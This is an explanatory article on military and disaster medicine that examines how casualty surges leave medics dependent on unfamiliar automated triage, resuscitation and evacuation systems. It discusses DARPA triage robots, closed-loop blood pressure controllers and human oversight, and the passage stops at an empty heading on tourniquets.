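# Relying on fully automated systems in mass-casualty emergencies when no human alternative is left

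## What the concern is

Relying on automated systems in mass-casualty emergencies is a problem in military and disaster medicine. A war, an earthquake or an epidemic can leave far more people hurt or sick than the staff can treat. A machine that sorts the wounded, adjusts their treatment or picks their hospital may then be the only help available. The people relying on it may never have used it before and may have no alternative if it fails.

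In *It's Not Just About the Algorithm*, an essay for the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Donham (2023) imagines a similar case. In 2028, armed drones find and strike a platoon of US Marines, leaving 40 critically wounded. The only unhurt Navy corpsman (the medic who serves with a Marine unit) is far from medical help. The corpsman has to work out whom to treat first, who can return to the fight and who needs evacuation, but cannot keep track of it all, and Marines with survivable wounds die untreated.

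Donham, a US Army officer, then gives the story another ending, in which the corpsman releases small drones that find the wounded Marines and measure their condition. An algorithm on a phone fixed to the corpsman's body armour immediately sorts the Marines, and the corpsman goes straight to those who need lifesaving treatment.

Donham does not say whether the corpsman has used this system before. If not, the corpsman has no experience of when its rankings go wrong. Checking the ranking on the phone would mean examining 40 people by hand, which proved impossible in the first version. If the phone then loses its link to the drones, the corpsman faces the same task as in the first version, with less time left. Donham notes that a lost data transfer at any point could make the algorithm malfunction.

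Put generally, the concern is a chain of five claims:

1. Casualties exceed staff.
2. The system becomes the only option, because everyone who could do its task is absent, hurt or busy.
3. The operator, meaning the person who uses, supervises or depends on the system, has not practised with it.
4. Errors go uncorrected, because the operator lacks the time to check the output or the experience to doubt it.
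5. Nobody can take over if the system fails.

Some links in this chain are stronger than others. Lack of practice probably makes uncorrected errors more likely, but a well-practised operator can miss them too. The last claim can hold even for a system that has never made a mistake, because a flat battery is enough to stop it working. Donham comes closest to describing the middle of the chain. He imagines an isolated, overwhelmed junior medic who defers to a partially automated algorithm, and asks who would answer for the deaths if the algorithm were wrong.

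Two remedies come up repeatedly. The first is for operators to practice with the system before they need it. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), people who assessed imagined human-robot teams thought that good collaboration "cannot be established naturally and immediately", and that some of the learning would have to happen on the job. Mass-casualty emergencies are rare, so operators would have few chances to learn that way. The second remedy is a fallback for when the system fails or cannot be used. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (2024) calls for fail-safe mechanisms and for protocols that let operators regain control after a failure.

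Practice addresses the third and fourth claims, and a fallback addresses the fifth. Neither adds medics, so a fallback that relies on a person taking over ignores the shortage that caused the problem.

### Casualties and categories

A mass-casualty incident is an event with more casualties than the available people and supplies can treat to the usual standard. Because the definition depends on those resources, the number of casualties can vary widely. In *Limitations of Triage in Military Mass Casualty Response*, Rush, Lauria and colleagues (2024) surveyed special operations medics about 29 real events between 1996 and 2022. The median event had 15 casualties and three people to care for them. The smallest had six casualties and the largest had 519.

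*Supplement A (Triage in TCCC) to TCCC Guidelines*, from the US military committee that writes guidelines for battlefield first aid (Tactical Combat Casualty Care, or TCCC), sorts mass-casualty incidents into three classes. In class 1, responders can manage the incident on the scene. In class 2, they have to put evacuation ahead of treatment. In class 3, they lack the means for either and turn to survival and palliative care. The concern about relying on automated systems is greatest in class 3.

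Military planners expect more mass-casualty emergencies in large-scale combat operations (war between comparably strong armed forces). In *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems in Resource-Limited Environments to Save Lives*, Umlauf, Remley and colleagues (2025) expect disrupted evacuation and casualty rates not seen since the Second World War. They see a similar strain on civilian staff in pandemics and natural disasters.

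Triage is the sorting of casualties by urgency and chance of survival, to decide whom to treat or evacuate first. The US Army's categories, as Butler (2025), in *Ethical Implications of Military Medicine in Large Scale Combat Operations*, gives them from the Army's field manual, are these:

- Immediate: patients who need care at once to save life, limb or eyesight.
- Delayed: patients who, after emergency treatment, can wait for the rest at little extra risk.
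- Minimal: patients who need limited treatment and can quickly return to duty.
- Expectant: patients so badly injured that only complicated and prolonged treatment would improve their chances.

Whether a patient is classed as expectant depends as much on the available resources as on the patient's condition. In a quiet, well-staffed hospital, someone with the same wounds might be treated first.

Other schemes sort casualties differently. START, a civilian method common in the United States, checks patients' ability to walk, breathing, circulation and response to simple commands. It then sorts them into immediate, delayed, minor and deceased, as *A comparison of SIEVE, SORT, and START triage training effectiveness* describes. The 2025 TCCC guidelines moved to a two-pass method, which Remley, Shackelford and colleagues (2025) describe in *Triage in Action*. On the first pass, responders separate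 urgent from non-urgent casualties and give immediate lifesaving care. On the second, they sort everyone into urgent, priority and routine.

| Condition of the casualty | Army field manual | START | TCCC, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will die without prompt care | Immediate | Immediate | Urgent |
| Serious, but can wait | Delayed | Delayed | Priority |
| Slight | Minimal | Minor | Routine |
| Dead, or beyond help with the means at hand | Expectant | Deceased | Routine |

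The categories match only roughly. A soldier at risk of losing a leg but not of dying is "immediate" in the field manual and can be "priority" under Tactical Combat Casualty Care (TCCC).

A category also does not settle the order of treatment. Butler describes proposals for "reverse triage" in large-scale combat, in which medics would first treat the soldiers who can return to duty soonest. Donham wants users to be able to adjust how much risk a triage algorithm accepts, so that commanders can conserve fighting strength. This matters for the fourth claim because an operator who does not know which policy the system follows cannot tell whether a lightly wounded Marine is at the top of the list by mistake or because of the policy.

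### How much the machine does

An official quoted in GovCIO Media's *Emerging Tech Shapes the Next Generation of Military Health Care* describes military medical technology as moving from automatic recording to recommendations, and then to semi- or fully autonomous care. The concern depends on what role a human has at each step.

Decision support informs or recommends while a person decides, as when a dashboard suggests a hospital for each casualty and the user accepts or declines. US law is stricter. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software escapes regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it is meant to let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software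 Guidance* (2026), a law firm commentary, reports the agency's view that software for time-critical decisions might not allow such a review. The agency has not defined "time-critical", but treating 40 critically wounded Marines would surely qualify. When one medic has that many patients, a triage app that only recommends may in effect make the decisions.

Under supervised automation, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) distinguishes a human "in the loop", whose input the system needs before it acts, from a human "on the loop", who oversees it. A medical example is a closed-loop controller, which measures a patient's state and adjusts treatment by itself to reach a set target. It might hold a casualty's blood pressure steady while a medic monitors the readings. In *The Medical Autonomous Care & Autonomous Movement (MACAM) Consortium*, Weiss,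 Morris and colleagues say that large-scale combat "will require autonomous medical care", and their group is working out human-on-the-loop arrangements for it.

A fully automated system decides and acts without a person approving each step, and in the hard case nobody is monitoring it either. *Precision Automated Critical Care Management (PACC-MAN)* (Johnson, 2026) describes a closed-loop platform meant partly for "unmanned en-route care", in which a casualty travels with no medic aboard. The medical magazine Proto (2022) reported that when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its In the Moment programme, it wanted a triage decision tool that was "human off the loop".

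A device's level of automation can change without anyone touching a setting. When a medic who is watching one controller turns to the next casualty, supervised automation becomes full automation. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on drone swarms in crisis response, lists as open questions what triggers a shift between levels of autonomy, who sets the thresholds, and what the swarm keeps doing after it loses its operator. In a mass-casualty incident, the trigger may simply be that the medic has too many casualties to keep supervising the device.

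Donham reports that many writers think AI should never have full control of high-consequence decisions. The US government's 2022 blueprint for automated systems took the same position. *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, a now-archived White House page, states that such systems should not intervene directly in medical care "without human consideration". This rule is reasonable when a person is available to consider the decision.

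### Choosing, preferring and having nothing else

A hospital that installs a triage system while it still employs triage nurses has chosen automation. Its managers compared the system with people who could do the work, and they can reverse the decision.

An operator who prefers automation would delegate a decision to it even with a competent colleague in the room. A British trial in October 2025 came close to measuring this preference. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* recounts how scientists from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, working with DARPA, first used desktop scenarios to record each participant's priorities, such as whether to treat an injured attacker or the victim first. Participants then entered simulated mass-casualty scenes in virtual reality and decided whether they would delegate to a lead medic whose priorities either matched or clashed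 with theirs. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. The trial therefore bears on whether shared priorities make people willing to delegate. It cannot show how far they would trust something they knew to be a machine, or what they would do if they were not free to refuse.

The corpsman has no human alternative to the system. Such an alternative would be a person who is present, competent and free to do the task in the system's place. The corpsman is present and competent but not free, and an unhurt rifleman who was free to help would lack the medical training. Orders, as well as shortages, can remove the alternative. Sara Gerke, a law professor whom Proto interviewed, asked whether users of a military triage tool would have to follow its decisions even when they disagree.

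Civilian policy covers milder forms of this situation. The White House page cites an unemployment benefits system in Colorado that required a smartphone to verify identity, with no human option readily available. A staffed telephone line would have solved that problem. The page's guidance for time-critical systems is to provide an immediate human fallback, such as a building manager who opens the door when the card reader fails. This fallback works because the manager has no more urgent task.

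But a fallback may be a simpler device or a written protocol instead of a person. *The Ten Second Triage Tool* reports a simulated field test of a quick triage method that responders with no healthcare training can use and that NHS England endorses for all emergency services.

People are locked in to a system when they have no human alternative or workable fallback and must keep using it whatever they think of it. Lock-in comes in degrees. In the 29 events that Rush and colleagues studied, medics never used formal algorithms or coloured markers, and they used four or more triage categories only once. They still carried out lifesaving treatment in 27 of the events. A corpsman whose phone dies can therefore do something useful without it, but most of those medics had colleagues and far fewer than 40 patients each.

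### What the evidence covers

Most of the evidence tests one part of the concern at a time. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) illustrates missing practice with a real emergency in which robot operators had to learn on the job how to open doors and cross rubble, under high stress and in protective clothing. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* describes how errors go uncorrected through "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders take an automated output as correct and move on. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. *A Stable Nuclear Future* warns that users may be unable to take over if their skills have faded or they do not understand the system.

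Joining these findings into one account is an inference. Each of the five claims is true some of the time, so all five are true at once less often than any one of them is. They are not independent, though, because the same surge that exhausts the staff also pushes people towards unfamiliar equipment.

The closest thing to a test of the whole problem is a Toronto simulation reported in *Using AI to Optimize Patient Transfer and Resource Utilization During Mass-Casualty Incidents* (Liu, Souza and colleagues, 2025). Six trauma experts and 24 medical trainees assigned casualties to hospitals in incidents with 20 and then 60 patients. Each participant worked with and without an AI agent's suggestions, and the agent also ran alone. In the larger incident, the trainees lost 6.92% of their simulated patients unaided and 2.88% with the agent. The experts lost 4.50% unaided, and the agent did better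 still when it ran alone.

The agent's results are strong, but the study's design leaves out most of the concern. All participants completed a training module first. They could choose when to ask for suggestions and whether to accept them, and the unaided runs show that they could do the task without the agent. No condition had the agent break down partway through. The agent had also learned its task from 10,000 simulated incidents, so testing it in a simulation favoured it. No published study appears to have tested the full chain by giving an unpractised operator 60 casualties, no colleagues and a system that fails halfway through.

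## How a surge of casualties removes the human alternative

A strike or an earthquake that injures many people at once usually also injures some of the people who would have treated them. Demand for care rises and supply falls within the same few minutes, so a medic can quickly stop being a realistic alternative to a machine.

### How long the last casualty waits

Suppose that N casualties need attention at once, that m medics divide them equally, and that each casualty takes t minutes. Before a medic gets to the last casualty, that person waits about

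(N/m − 1) × t minutes.

For the lone corpsman in Donham's story, N is 40 and m is 1. If triage takes two minutes per Marine, the last Marine waits 39 × 2 = 78 minutes for a first assessment. If treatment takes ten minutes per Marine, the last Marine waits 390 minutes, or six and a half hours, and the average wait is 195 minutes. If the corpsman triages everyone before treating anyone, the last Marine waits 470 minutes for treatment.

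The times per casualty are illustrative. Applying a tourniquet can take a minute and treating a blocked airway much longer, so the table varies both the time per casualty and the number of medics. It shows how many minutes the last of 40 casualties waits.

| Medics | 1 minute each | 2 minutes each | 5 minutes each | 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 78 | 195 | 390 |
| 2 | 19 | 38 | 95 | 190 |
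| 4 | 9 | 18 | 45 | 90 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 40 |

If 40 casualties each need ten minutes of care, adding a second medic shortens the last casualty's wait by 200 minutes, while going from four medics to eight shortens it by only 50. Gaining a medic, or having one hit, therefore changes the wait most for small teams. In the median event that Rush and colleagues surveyed, with 15 casualties and three people to care for them, the last casualty would wait 40 minutes, which is hard on a medical team but still within what people can do.

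The last casualty's wait can overstate the harm, because if the medic has sorted well, the last person in the queue is the one least harmed by waiting. Good sorting helps less in Donham's case, where all 40 are critical. Triage may also take far less than two minutes per casualty. Remley and colleagues report that responders often drop formal triage for simpler, faster methods. At 30 seconds each, the corpsman would finish sorting in 20 minutes. An algorithm that ranked all 40 Marines at once would save those 20 minutes too, but the 390 minutes of treatment would remain.

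### When the medics are hit too

If a strike leaves a unit with 40 casualties and four medics, the last casualty might wait 90 minutes for treatment. If the strike also disables two of the medics, there would be 42 casualties and two medics, and the wait would more than double to 200 minutes, although the number of casualties rises by only 5%.

*To Conserve the Fighting Strength*, an article by Brown, a US Army colonel, on where to place medical units, describes the battle for Saipan in the Second World War, in which 27 of the 40 members of one battalion's medical section were wounded. If all 27 had stopped work, each of the remaining 13 would have had about three times as many patients. But two wounded medical officers kept working until others relieved them, so counting wounded medics somewhat overstates the loss of care.

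The World Health Organization verified 1,503 attacks on health care in Ukraine in the first 18 months of the full-scale war (Kim, Bruni and colleagues, 2024, *Typology and implications of verified attacks on health care in Ukraine*). Of these, 83% involved heavy weapons, and 37% came in the first six weeks, when hospitals had had the least time to adapt. The total counts incidents, so it does not show how many staff were lost.

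The wounded also depend on people who are not medics. A strike may kill the officer who assigns evacuation vehicles. Or it may kill the only soldier in the unit trained on the triage system, leaving the survivors with working equipment that none of them knows how to use.

Civilian hospitals lose staff in other ways, mainly because people flee, but the evidence from Ukraine is fairly reassuring. *A Comparison of Ukrainian Hospital Services and Functions* covers 74 hospitals, which on average hired slightly more people than they lost after the invasion. Each lost an average of 7.9 physicians, 10.3 nurses and 21.6 other staff, and hired 8.3 physicians, 10.6 nurses and 26.2 others. Relatively few staff died or were injured.

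Averages can hide conditions in the worst-hit places, though. *Hospital care in times of crisis*, a paper on whether German hospitals are ready for war, cites reports that clinics in contested parts of Ukraine lost up to 30% of their staff. People from other fields took over some of the nursing, medical and technical work. A 30% loss leaves each remaining worker with 43% more patients, even if no extra casualties arrive. Hiring can replace these workers over weeks or months, but not in time for patients who need surgery the same day.

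### How many casualties planners expect

Up to 55% of a force could become casualties in a large-scale war, according to *Large-Scale Combat Operations Will Bring New Medical Ethics Challenges* (Wissemann, 2023), which attributes the forecast to the US Army's simulated "warfighter" exercises. *Army Medical Capacity*, a historical study by Sheets for the US Army War College, gives the details from a 2020 article by Matthew Fandre, an Army surgeon. A simulated force of about 100,000 took 50,000 to 55,000 casualties in eight days. Between 10,000 and 15,000 died, about as many returned to duty, and 30,000 to 35,000 needed evacuation. The US military's transport command expected to fly only 250 to 1,000 casualties a day back to the United States, or at most 8,000 over the eight days.

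Donham gives about 50,000 casualties in eight days for a 90,000-soldier corps whose own medical brigade has about 350 hospital beds. This casualty figure is so close to the earlier one that it probably comes from the same exercises, so it adds little independent support.

Other exercises produced different casualty figures. Military Times' *21000 casualties in seven days* (2023) reports a wargame in which a corps lost 21,000 soldiers in a week, nearly half its strength. In Talisman Sabre 23, a multinational exercise that Wissemann describes, the prediction was 8,500 casualties among 30,000 people over 18 days. That is about 1.6% of the force per day, compared with 6% to 7% in the warfighter exercises. A medical service that could cope with the lower rate might be overwhelmed at the higher one.

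Such forecasts have also been badly wrong. Sheets recounts a US exercise in July 1990 that simulated an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait or Saudi Arabia, in which the American corps that stopped the invasion took 50% casualties. In the real war a few months later, 143 US service members died in action and 467 were wounded. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the exercise modelled a hasty defence and the United States attacked after a long build-up. Still, it is a good reason to treat 55% as a case to prepare for and not as a prediction.

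The newest public estimates come from Germany. In September 2025 the country's surgeon general, Ralf Hoffmann, said about 1,000 wounded troops a day was a realistic figure for a large war between NATO and Russia (Siebold, *Germany plans for 1,000 wounded troops per day*, Reuters). The German armed forces run five hospitals with 1,800 beds in total (European Pravda, *Bunderswehr general prepares country for potential Russian attack*, 2026). Even if all the beds were empty at the start, they would fill in under two days at that rate, so the plan depends on civilian hospitals.

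German hospitals would be short of suitable staff during a surge of war casualties. Meduza (2026) reports in *Bloomberg: Germany is preparing hospitals for a possible Russian attack on NATO* that only a few hundred doctors in Germany have treated combat trauma and gunshot wounds. Private health companies fear that call-ups and volunteering could affect up to 20% of their workers in some regions.

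Whether a medic can reach everyone in time depends on how many people are hurt nearby at once. Army Times describes a scenario for 2030 that Colonel James Jones, an Army planner, presented at a conference. Rockets and artillery hit one armoured division and cause 500 critical casualties. If each casualty took ten minutes to treat, the division would need 72 medics free at once to reach the last of them within an hour. It probably has that many, but they would all have to be where the rockets and shells landed.

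A steady flow of casualties can overwhelm medics, just as a single strike can. Dilday (2026), in *From MASCAL to Campaign Medicine*, argues from the wars in Ukraine and Gaza that field hospitals should train for both sustained flows and sudden surges. A medic who spends ten minutes on each person can treat six an hour. If ten arrive every hour, the queue grows by four an hour. After 12 hours, 48 people are waiting, and the newest arrival faces an eight-hour wait.

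### Why help from outside may not come

In Iraq and Afghanistan, an overloaded medic could usually call a helicopter. US policy was to get the wounded into surgery within 60 minutes, the "golden hour". Brown reports that the share of casualties who died fell from 13.7% before the policy to 7.6% after it, and credits the policy with part of the drop. But such fast evacuation depended on control of the air, which planners do not expect to have against Russia or China.

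Hilmer, a US combat medic, writes in the opinion piece *Lessons for combat medicine from the Ukraine conflict* that Russia has lost at least 166 helicopters, largely to modern air defences. Both sides now keep helicopters further from the front, and Ukraine relies heavily on ground vehicles to move the wounded.

Drones threaten those vehicles as well. According to RBC-Ukraine, Hoffmann told reporters that Ukraine often cannot evacuate its wounded because Russian drones are "buzzing overhead everywhere", and that some need hours of stabilising care at the front. Mukhina (2026), in *15-kilometer flight into kill zone*, reports on a soldier who had lost a foot and was stranded for 57 days, where no vehicle could reach him, until a drone flew him out. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's Medical Evacuations Go Airborne*, writes that thousands of Ukrainian troops have lost limbs while trapped on the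 front line.

In the Pacific, distance would add to the problem. Brown notes that some British casualties in the 1982 Falklands War took 36 hours to reach a hospital ship, and that evacuation from Guadalcanal to surgery at sea during the Second World War often took more than three days.

Some evacuation routes staffed by people stay open. *Characteristics of Medical Evacuation by Train in Ukraine, 2022* describes how the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières looked for ways to relieve crowded hospitals when flying was unsafe and long road journeys were difficult. Trains could take patients to safer regions with staff on board. This relieves the hospitals behind the front, but someone still has to carry wounded soldiers out of the trenches.

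Losing evacuation also creates work that the formula leaves out, because the medic must repeatedly check patients who cannot leave. If each of the 40 Marines needs only five minutes of attention an hour, they need 200 minutes an hour in total, enough to occupy more than three medics full-time. One medic working without a break could look after 12.

Remote advice can give a medic access to skills that nobody nearby has. In the Army's 2030 scenario, surgeons as far away as the Walter Reed military hospital near Washington advise medics at the front. Army Times also describes a plan for a medic in mixed-reality goggles to open a wounded soldier's abdomen while a distant surgeon gives instructions. This needs a network that can carry live video off a battlefield.

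An enemy can cut that link by jamming it (drowning the radio signal in noise) or by attacking the network behind it. Sheets warns that even a brief loss of the network at the wrong time could cost lives. Gurney, Pamplin and colleagues (2024), in *The "Survival Chain"*, list lost communications among the main risks to casualties waiting for evacuation, and call for technology to counter electronic and cyber attacks. These warnings are informed, but neither work estimates how often a medic's call would fail.

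Even with a perfect connection, a surgeon could advise the corpsman but not help with the physical work. While the surgeon talks the corpsman through one operation, the other 39 Marines wait. Advice about whom to treat first would be more useful because it takes less time, but the surgeon would need someone to describe or film the casualties. If many units called at once, the surgeons would soon have queues of their own.

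### What responders in Ukraine described

In *Modern Military Mass Casualty Response*, Hildreth, Cole and colleagues (2025) asked medical responders about their experiences of mass-casualty events. They recruited volunteers at a symposium in Warsaw in autumn 2024 and held 90-minute interviews, with interpreters for those who wanted them. Of the ten people in the sample, they kept the eight whose experience came from the current war in Ukraine. One researcher coded the transcripts, another checked the coding, and the team grouped the results into four themes: training, triage, communication and teamwork, and psychological strain.

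The responders had no common way of sorting casualties. One team separated surgical from non-surgical cases, and another sent everyone who could walk to a tent. One medic worked through the same sequence of checks on each of three or four casualties in turn, and another started with the nearest. Several stressed that they had to keep reassessing people, so the minutes per casualty in the formula cover only the first assessment.

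The interviews also show the supply of help falling as demand for it rises. One responder was too badly hurt to walk but stayed about 30 metres from enemy lines for two hours to stabilise other wounded soldiers. Another, who lacked good communications, had to go to the commander to find out who was in charge, where the treatment points were and which evacuation routes to use. If the commander had been killed, that information might have been lost too.

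Several responders praised practicing as a team. One said that after many such events, team members knew what the others were about to do. But other responders found that their training scenarios, which came from Iraq and Afghanistan, did not match the war they faced.

Eight volunteers are too few to show how common any of this is. The sample also leaves out responders who died and anyone who could not leave the war to attend a symposium in Warsaw. It therefore probably misses the worst events, in which no medic was left to interview.

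### Whether more people could close the gap

Many military doctors would respond by training more people. At the conference covered by Military Times, Major General Michael Talley, then head of the Army's medical training centre, described a pilot programme to train every medic to paramedic level. He also pointed to the 75th Ranger Regiment, an elite infantry unit whose soldiers all have extra medical training. Gurney and colleagues want more non-medics to learn to control bleeding so medics can concentrate on the worst injuries. They note that 88% of preventable deaths in recent wars occurred before the casualty reached a treatment facility.

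Unhurt soldiers can shorten the wait for care without any machine. Suppose eight of them can each deal with a casualty's worst bleeding in two minutes. The last of 40 casualties then waits eight minutes for that help, compared with 78 if a lone medic did it all. Wissemann gives the usual mix of wounded as roughly 10% immediate, 30% delayed and 50% minimal, with the rest expectant. If the soldiers look after the minimal and expectant casualties, the medic has 16 people to treat, and the last of them waits 150 minutes. The medic treats the four immediate cases first, so the last of those waits only 30 minutes.

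This works when most of the wounds are slight and enough soldiers are unhurt and free to help. Neither is true in Donham's scenario, where all 40 casualties are critical and a Marine rifle platoon has only a few more members than that. Even where there are helpers, an attack may still be going on, and soldiers can't return fire while they are giving first aid. The Army's 2030 scenario includes advanced first-aid training for all troops, but its planners still wanted telemedicine and robotic evacuation.

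Training medics better does not have the same effect as adding more of them. A paramedic can save people whom a basic medic would lose, but the extra procedures take time, so the queue may move more slowly. Medics also currently get little training in mass-casualty response. *Enhancing Mass Casualty Response in the U.S. Department of Defense* found that 18 courses for medics and corpsmen included between 3 and 18 hours on it. Talley thought that changing the courses would be easier than keeping the skills up afterwards.

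Adding medics helps as long as they survive. Six medics spending ten minutes on each Marine could reach all 40 within an hour, but few platoons could spare that many people, and medics who travel with the platoon are exposed to the same drones. Medics held further back are safer, but they have to reach the wounded along the roads that evacuation vehicles cannot use.

By Brown's figures, a US division has one air ambulance company with 15 helicopters, each of which normally carries two severely wounded patients, so a full lift moves 30. The 500 critical casualties in the Army's scenario would need 17 lifts. If a round trip took two hours, the last patients would wait more than 30 hours for a helicopter, even if none broke down or was shot down.

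Brown proposes putting surgical teams and holding beds close to the front to shorten the journey. The kind of Army medical company Brown has in mind can hold 20 or 40 patients for up to 72 hours, depending on its type. One of the larger companies could take in Donham's whole platoon if someone could get the Marines there, but it would then have no beds for the next platoon. Brown accepts that surgeons so far forward might be killed, but argues that more people would die if the surgeons were kept back.

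## What automated systems can do when no medic is free

When neither extra medics nor a surgical team can get close enough to help, the wounded depend on equipment that is with them or can reach them. To replace the corpsman in Donham's story, machines would have to assess 40 Marines, treat their bleeding, share out the blood and get them to a hospital. Engineers have built systems for each of these jobs but have tested them mostly in simulations, on animals or in staged exercises. Almost every system still needs a person for some physical step, such as inserting a needle or lifting a casualty.

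### Assessing casualties from a distance

In the DARPA Triage Challenge, teams compete to find and examine casualties using robots that don't touch them. For the first physical round, DARPA staged an open battlefield, an ambushed convoy and a plane crash, with volunteers and medical mannequins as the wounded. The robots had up to 30 minutes in each scene and no human help. Team Chiron, which included researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, came fourth out of 11. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team's system worked.

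The robot carried a colour camera, a thermal camera, a microphone, a radar and a laser scanner. Separate AI models each used this data to detect one sign. Together they had to fill in nine items for every casualty: bleeding, breathing, wounds in four parts of the body, and three signs of alertness. DARPA's observers awarded up to 12 points per casualty, eight of them for bleeding and breathing. Correct answers on these two were worth half as much in the second half of the run.

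Working separately, the models left most of the form blank. They answered 55 of the 180 items for the 20 casualties on the battlefield and in the convoy, and got 25 right.

The team's remedy was a Bayesian network, which is a map of how conditions influence one another, with probabilities attached. It rests on this formula:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Each X is an item on the form, and its "parents" are the items that directly influence it. Even if every item had only two possible values, nine items would have 512 combinations, and nobody has enough data on mass-casualty incidents to estimate how common each one is. With the formula, engineers need numbers only for the direct influences. Three experts in emergency medicine described these influences in words, and the engineers converted the descriptions into probabilities. They turned "A leg amputation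 almost always causes severe bleeding" into a probability between 0.8 and 0.95, and gave looser connections 0.4 to 0.6. They set the chance that a casualty with a head wound has closed eyes at 0.7.

The network can also calculate the probability of a cause from a sign. Suppose the robot can see that a casualty's eyes are closed but cannot see the back of the head. Assume, for illustration, that 30 of every 100 casualties have a head wound, and that 20% of the others also have their eyes closed. Of the 30 with head wounds, 21 (70%) have closed eyes, as do 14 of the 70 without. So 21 of the 35 casualties with closed eyes, or 60%, have a head wound. Seeing closed eyes therefore doubles the probability of a wound from 30% to 60%, which makes "wound" the better answer, though it would be wrong for 14 of the 35.

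With the network added, the system answered 171 of the 180 items and got 96 right. The table gives correct answers out of answers attempted.

| Item | Separate models | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 6 of 12 | 12 of 19 |
| Breathing trouble | 5 of 6 | 16 of 19 |
| Head wound | none attempted | 15 of 19 |
| Torso wound | none attempted | 11 of 19 |
| Leg wound or amputation | 8 of 14 | 11 of 19 |
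| Arm wound or amputation | 3 of 14 | 8 of 19 |
| Eyes | 0 of 1 | 8 of 19 |
| Speech | 3 of 8 | 7 of 19 |
| Movement | none attempted | 8 of 19 |

The share of all items that the system got right rose from 14% to 53%, but the accuracy of the answers it gave rose only from 46% to 56%. Because it gave many more answers, the number of wrong ones rose from 30 to 75. The competition penalized a wrong answer no more than a blank, but for a lone corpsman a wrong answer could be much worse. The corpsman can see that a blank needs checking, but can't spot a wrong "no severe bleeding" without examining the Marine. On that item, the most urgent of the nine, the system was right 12 times out of 19, compared with about half the time for a coin toss.

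Some of the errors probably start with the camera models' labels, which the network treats as certain. If the label is "amputation", the network might put the chance of severe bleeding at 90%. But if amputation labels are right only 8 times in 14, as the robot's leg labels were overall, and 20% of casualties without an amputation bleed severely, the real chance is about 60%. Rusiecki and colleagues plan to let the network give less weight to doubtful readings.

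The design copes well with missing data. If dust blocks one sensor, the network uses the others. It needs less than a millisecond to run on a cheap, old computer. But a hardware failure before the plane crash scenario left the team without consistent data from one of its three runs, and the network could not make up for that.

These results come from 20 casualties in an early round, and the team expected later rounds to bring more complex injuries and worse conditions. The system also outputs only a list of findings, so a person or another program still has to turn 40 such lists into an order of treatment. The team names scheduling care as future work.

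A British project, ATRACT, aimed to use a drone to help medics triage injured soldiers. Edge Hill University led it, with three other universities, from April 2023 to April 2026. The drone would find the soldiers, monitor their vital signs and wound severity, and keep updating a triage prediction for a medic who could not easily move between them. It would also send the data to a medical team flying in, so the crew could decide whom to load first. Edge Hill's account of the project gives no test results, so it is better evidence of what British researchers think medics need than of what a drone can do.

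### Replacing lost blood

A casualty who has lost a lot of blood can go into haemorrhagic shock, in which the organs no longer get enough oxygen. After stopping the bleeding, a medic gives blood or other fluid through a vein, then repeatedly checks the blood pressure and adjusts the flow. A closed-loop controller can take over the checking and adjusting.

Rodgers, Berard and colleagues (2024), in *In Vivo Evaluation of Two Hemorrhagic Shock Resuscitation Controllers*, tested two such controllers at the US Army Institute of Surgical Research. The first, the adaptive resuscitation controller, works out how strongly each patient responds to fluid. The pressures and flow rates in this example are illustrative, but the method is the one in the study:

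1. A person puts a line into a vein, connects the pump and sets a target, such as a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) of 65 mmHg.
2. The pump gives 100 mL in the first minute. If the pressure rises from 35 to 40 mmHg, each millilitre has added 0.05 mmHg.
3. The controller aims for a rise of 6 mmHg a minute. Dividing 6 by 0.05 gives a flow of 120 mL a minute.
4. After each new reading, the controller updates its estimate of the patient's response. If the estimate falls to 0.04 mmHg per millilitre, the flow goes up to 150 mL a minute.
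5. At the target, the flow drops to zero. It starts again if the pressure falls.

The researchers wanted this to work with an ordinary arm cuff, which might give a reading only once a minute. The controller needs one every 15 seconds, so they filled the gaps by extending a straight line through the last two readings. If those were 40 and 46, the controller would use 47.5, 49, 50.5 and 52 for the next minute. If the patient started bleeding again just after the second reading, the pump would run for most of that minute on estimates that were still rising.

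The second controller uses fuzzy logic, which blends simple rules about how far the pressure is from the target and how fast it is changing. For example, one rule sets a high flow when the pressure is very low and dropping fast.

The team tested each controller on five anaesthetised pigs. They bled the pigs until their blood pressure fell to 35 mmHg, stopped the bleeding, and let the controller give back up to a litre of the animal's own blood, followed by a salt solution. Both controllers brought every pig to its target pressure, the adaptive one in 2.2 minutes on average and the fuzzy one in 1.4, and kept it there or above for most of the following hour. Not counting overshoots, which matter less in a patient who has lost blood, the controllers scored 95% and 96% respectively for keeping the pressure up.

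These are good results for a pilot study, but without a control group they can't show whether the controllers did better than a medic would have. The team also took the readings from a tube inside an artery, sampling once a minute to imitate a cuff. When they put real cuffs on the tails of nine pigs, the cuffs gave a reading only 72% of the time and came within 10 mmHg of the true pressure only 55% of the time. Poor readings were more common when the pressure was low, which is when the patient most needs the pump.

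A cuff should fit a human arm better than a pig's tail, though Rodgers and colleagues still expect some trouble at low pressures. They also tried a deep learning model that estimates blood pressure from the type of light sensor used to measure blood oxygen. The model always produced a reading, but its readings were acceptably close 91% of the time in one pig and 24% in another. Wrong readings would be harder for an operator to notice than a cuff that had stopped giving readings.

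A controller could save a medic a lot of time if the sensors worked. For example, if controllers cut the attention each of the 40 Marines needs from five minutes an hour to one, a single medic could look after all of them in 40 minutes of every hour. The medic would still have to put in 40 lines first, which would take two hours at three minutes each.

### Keeping the tourniquet tight

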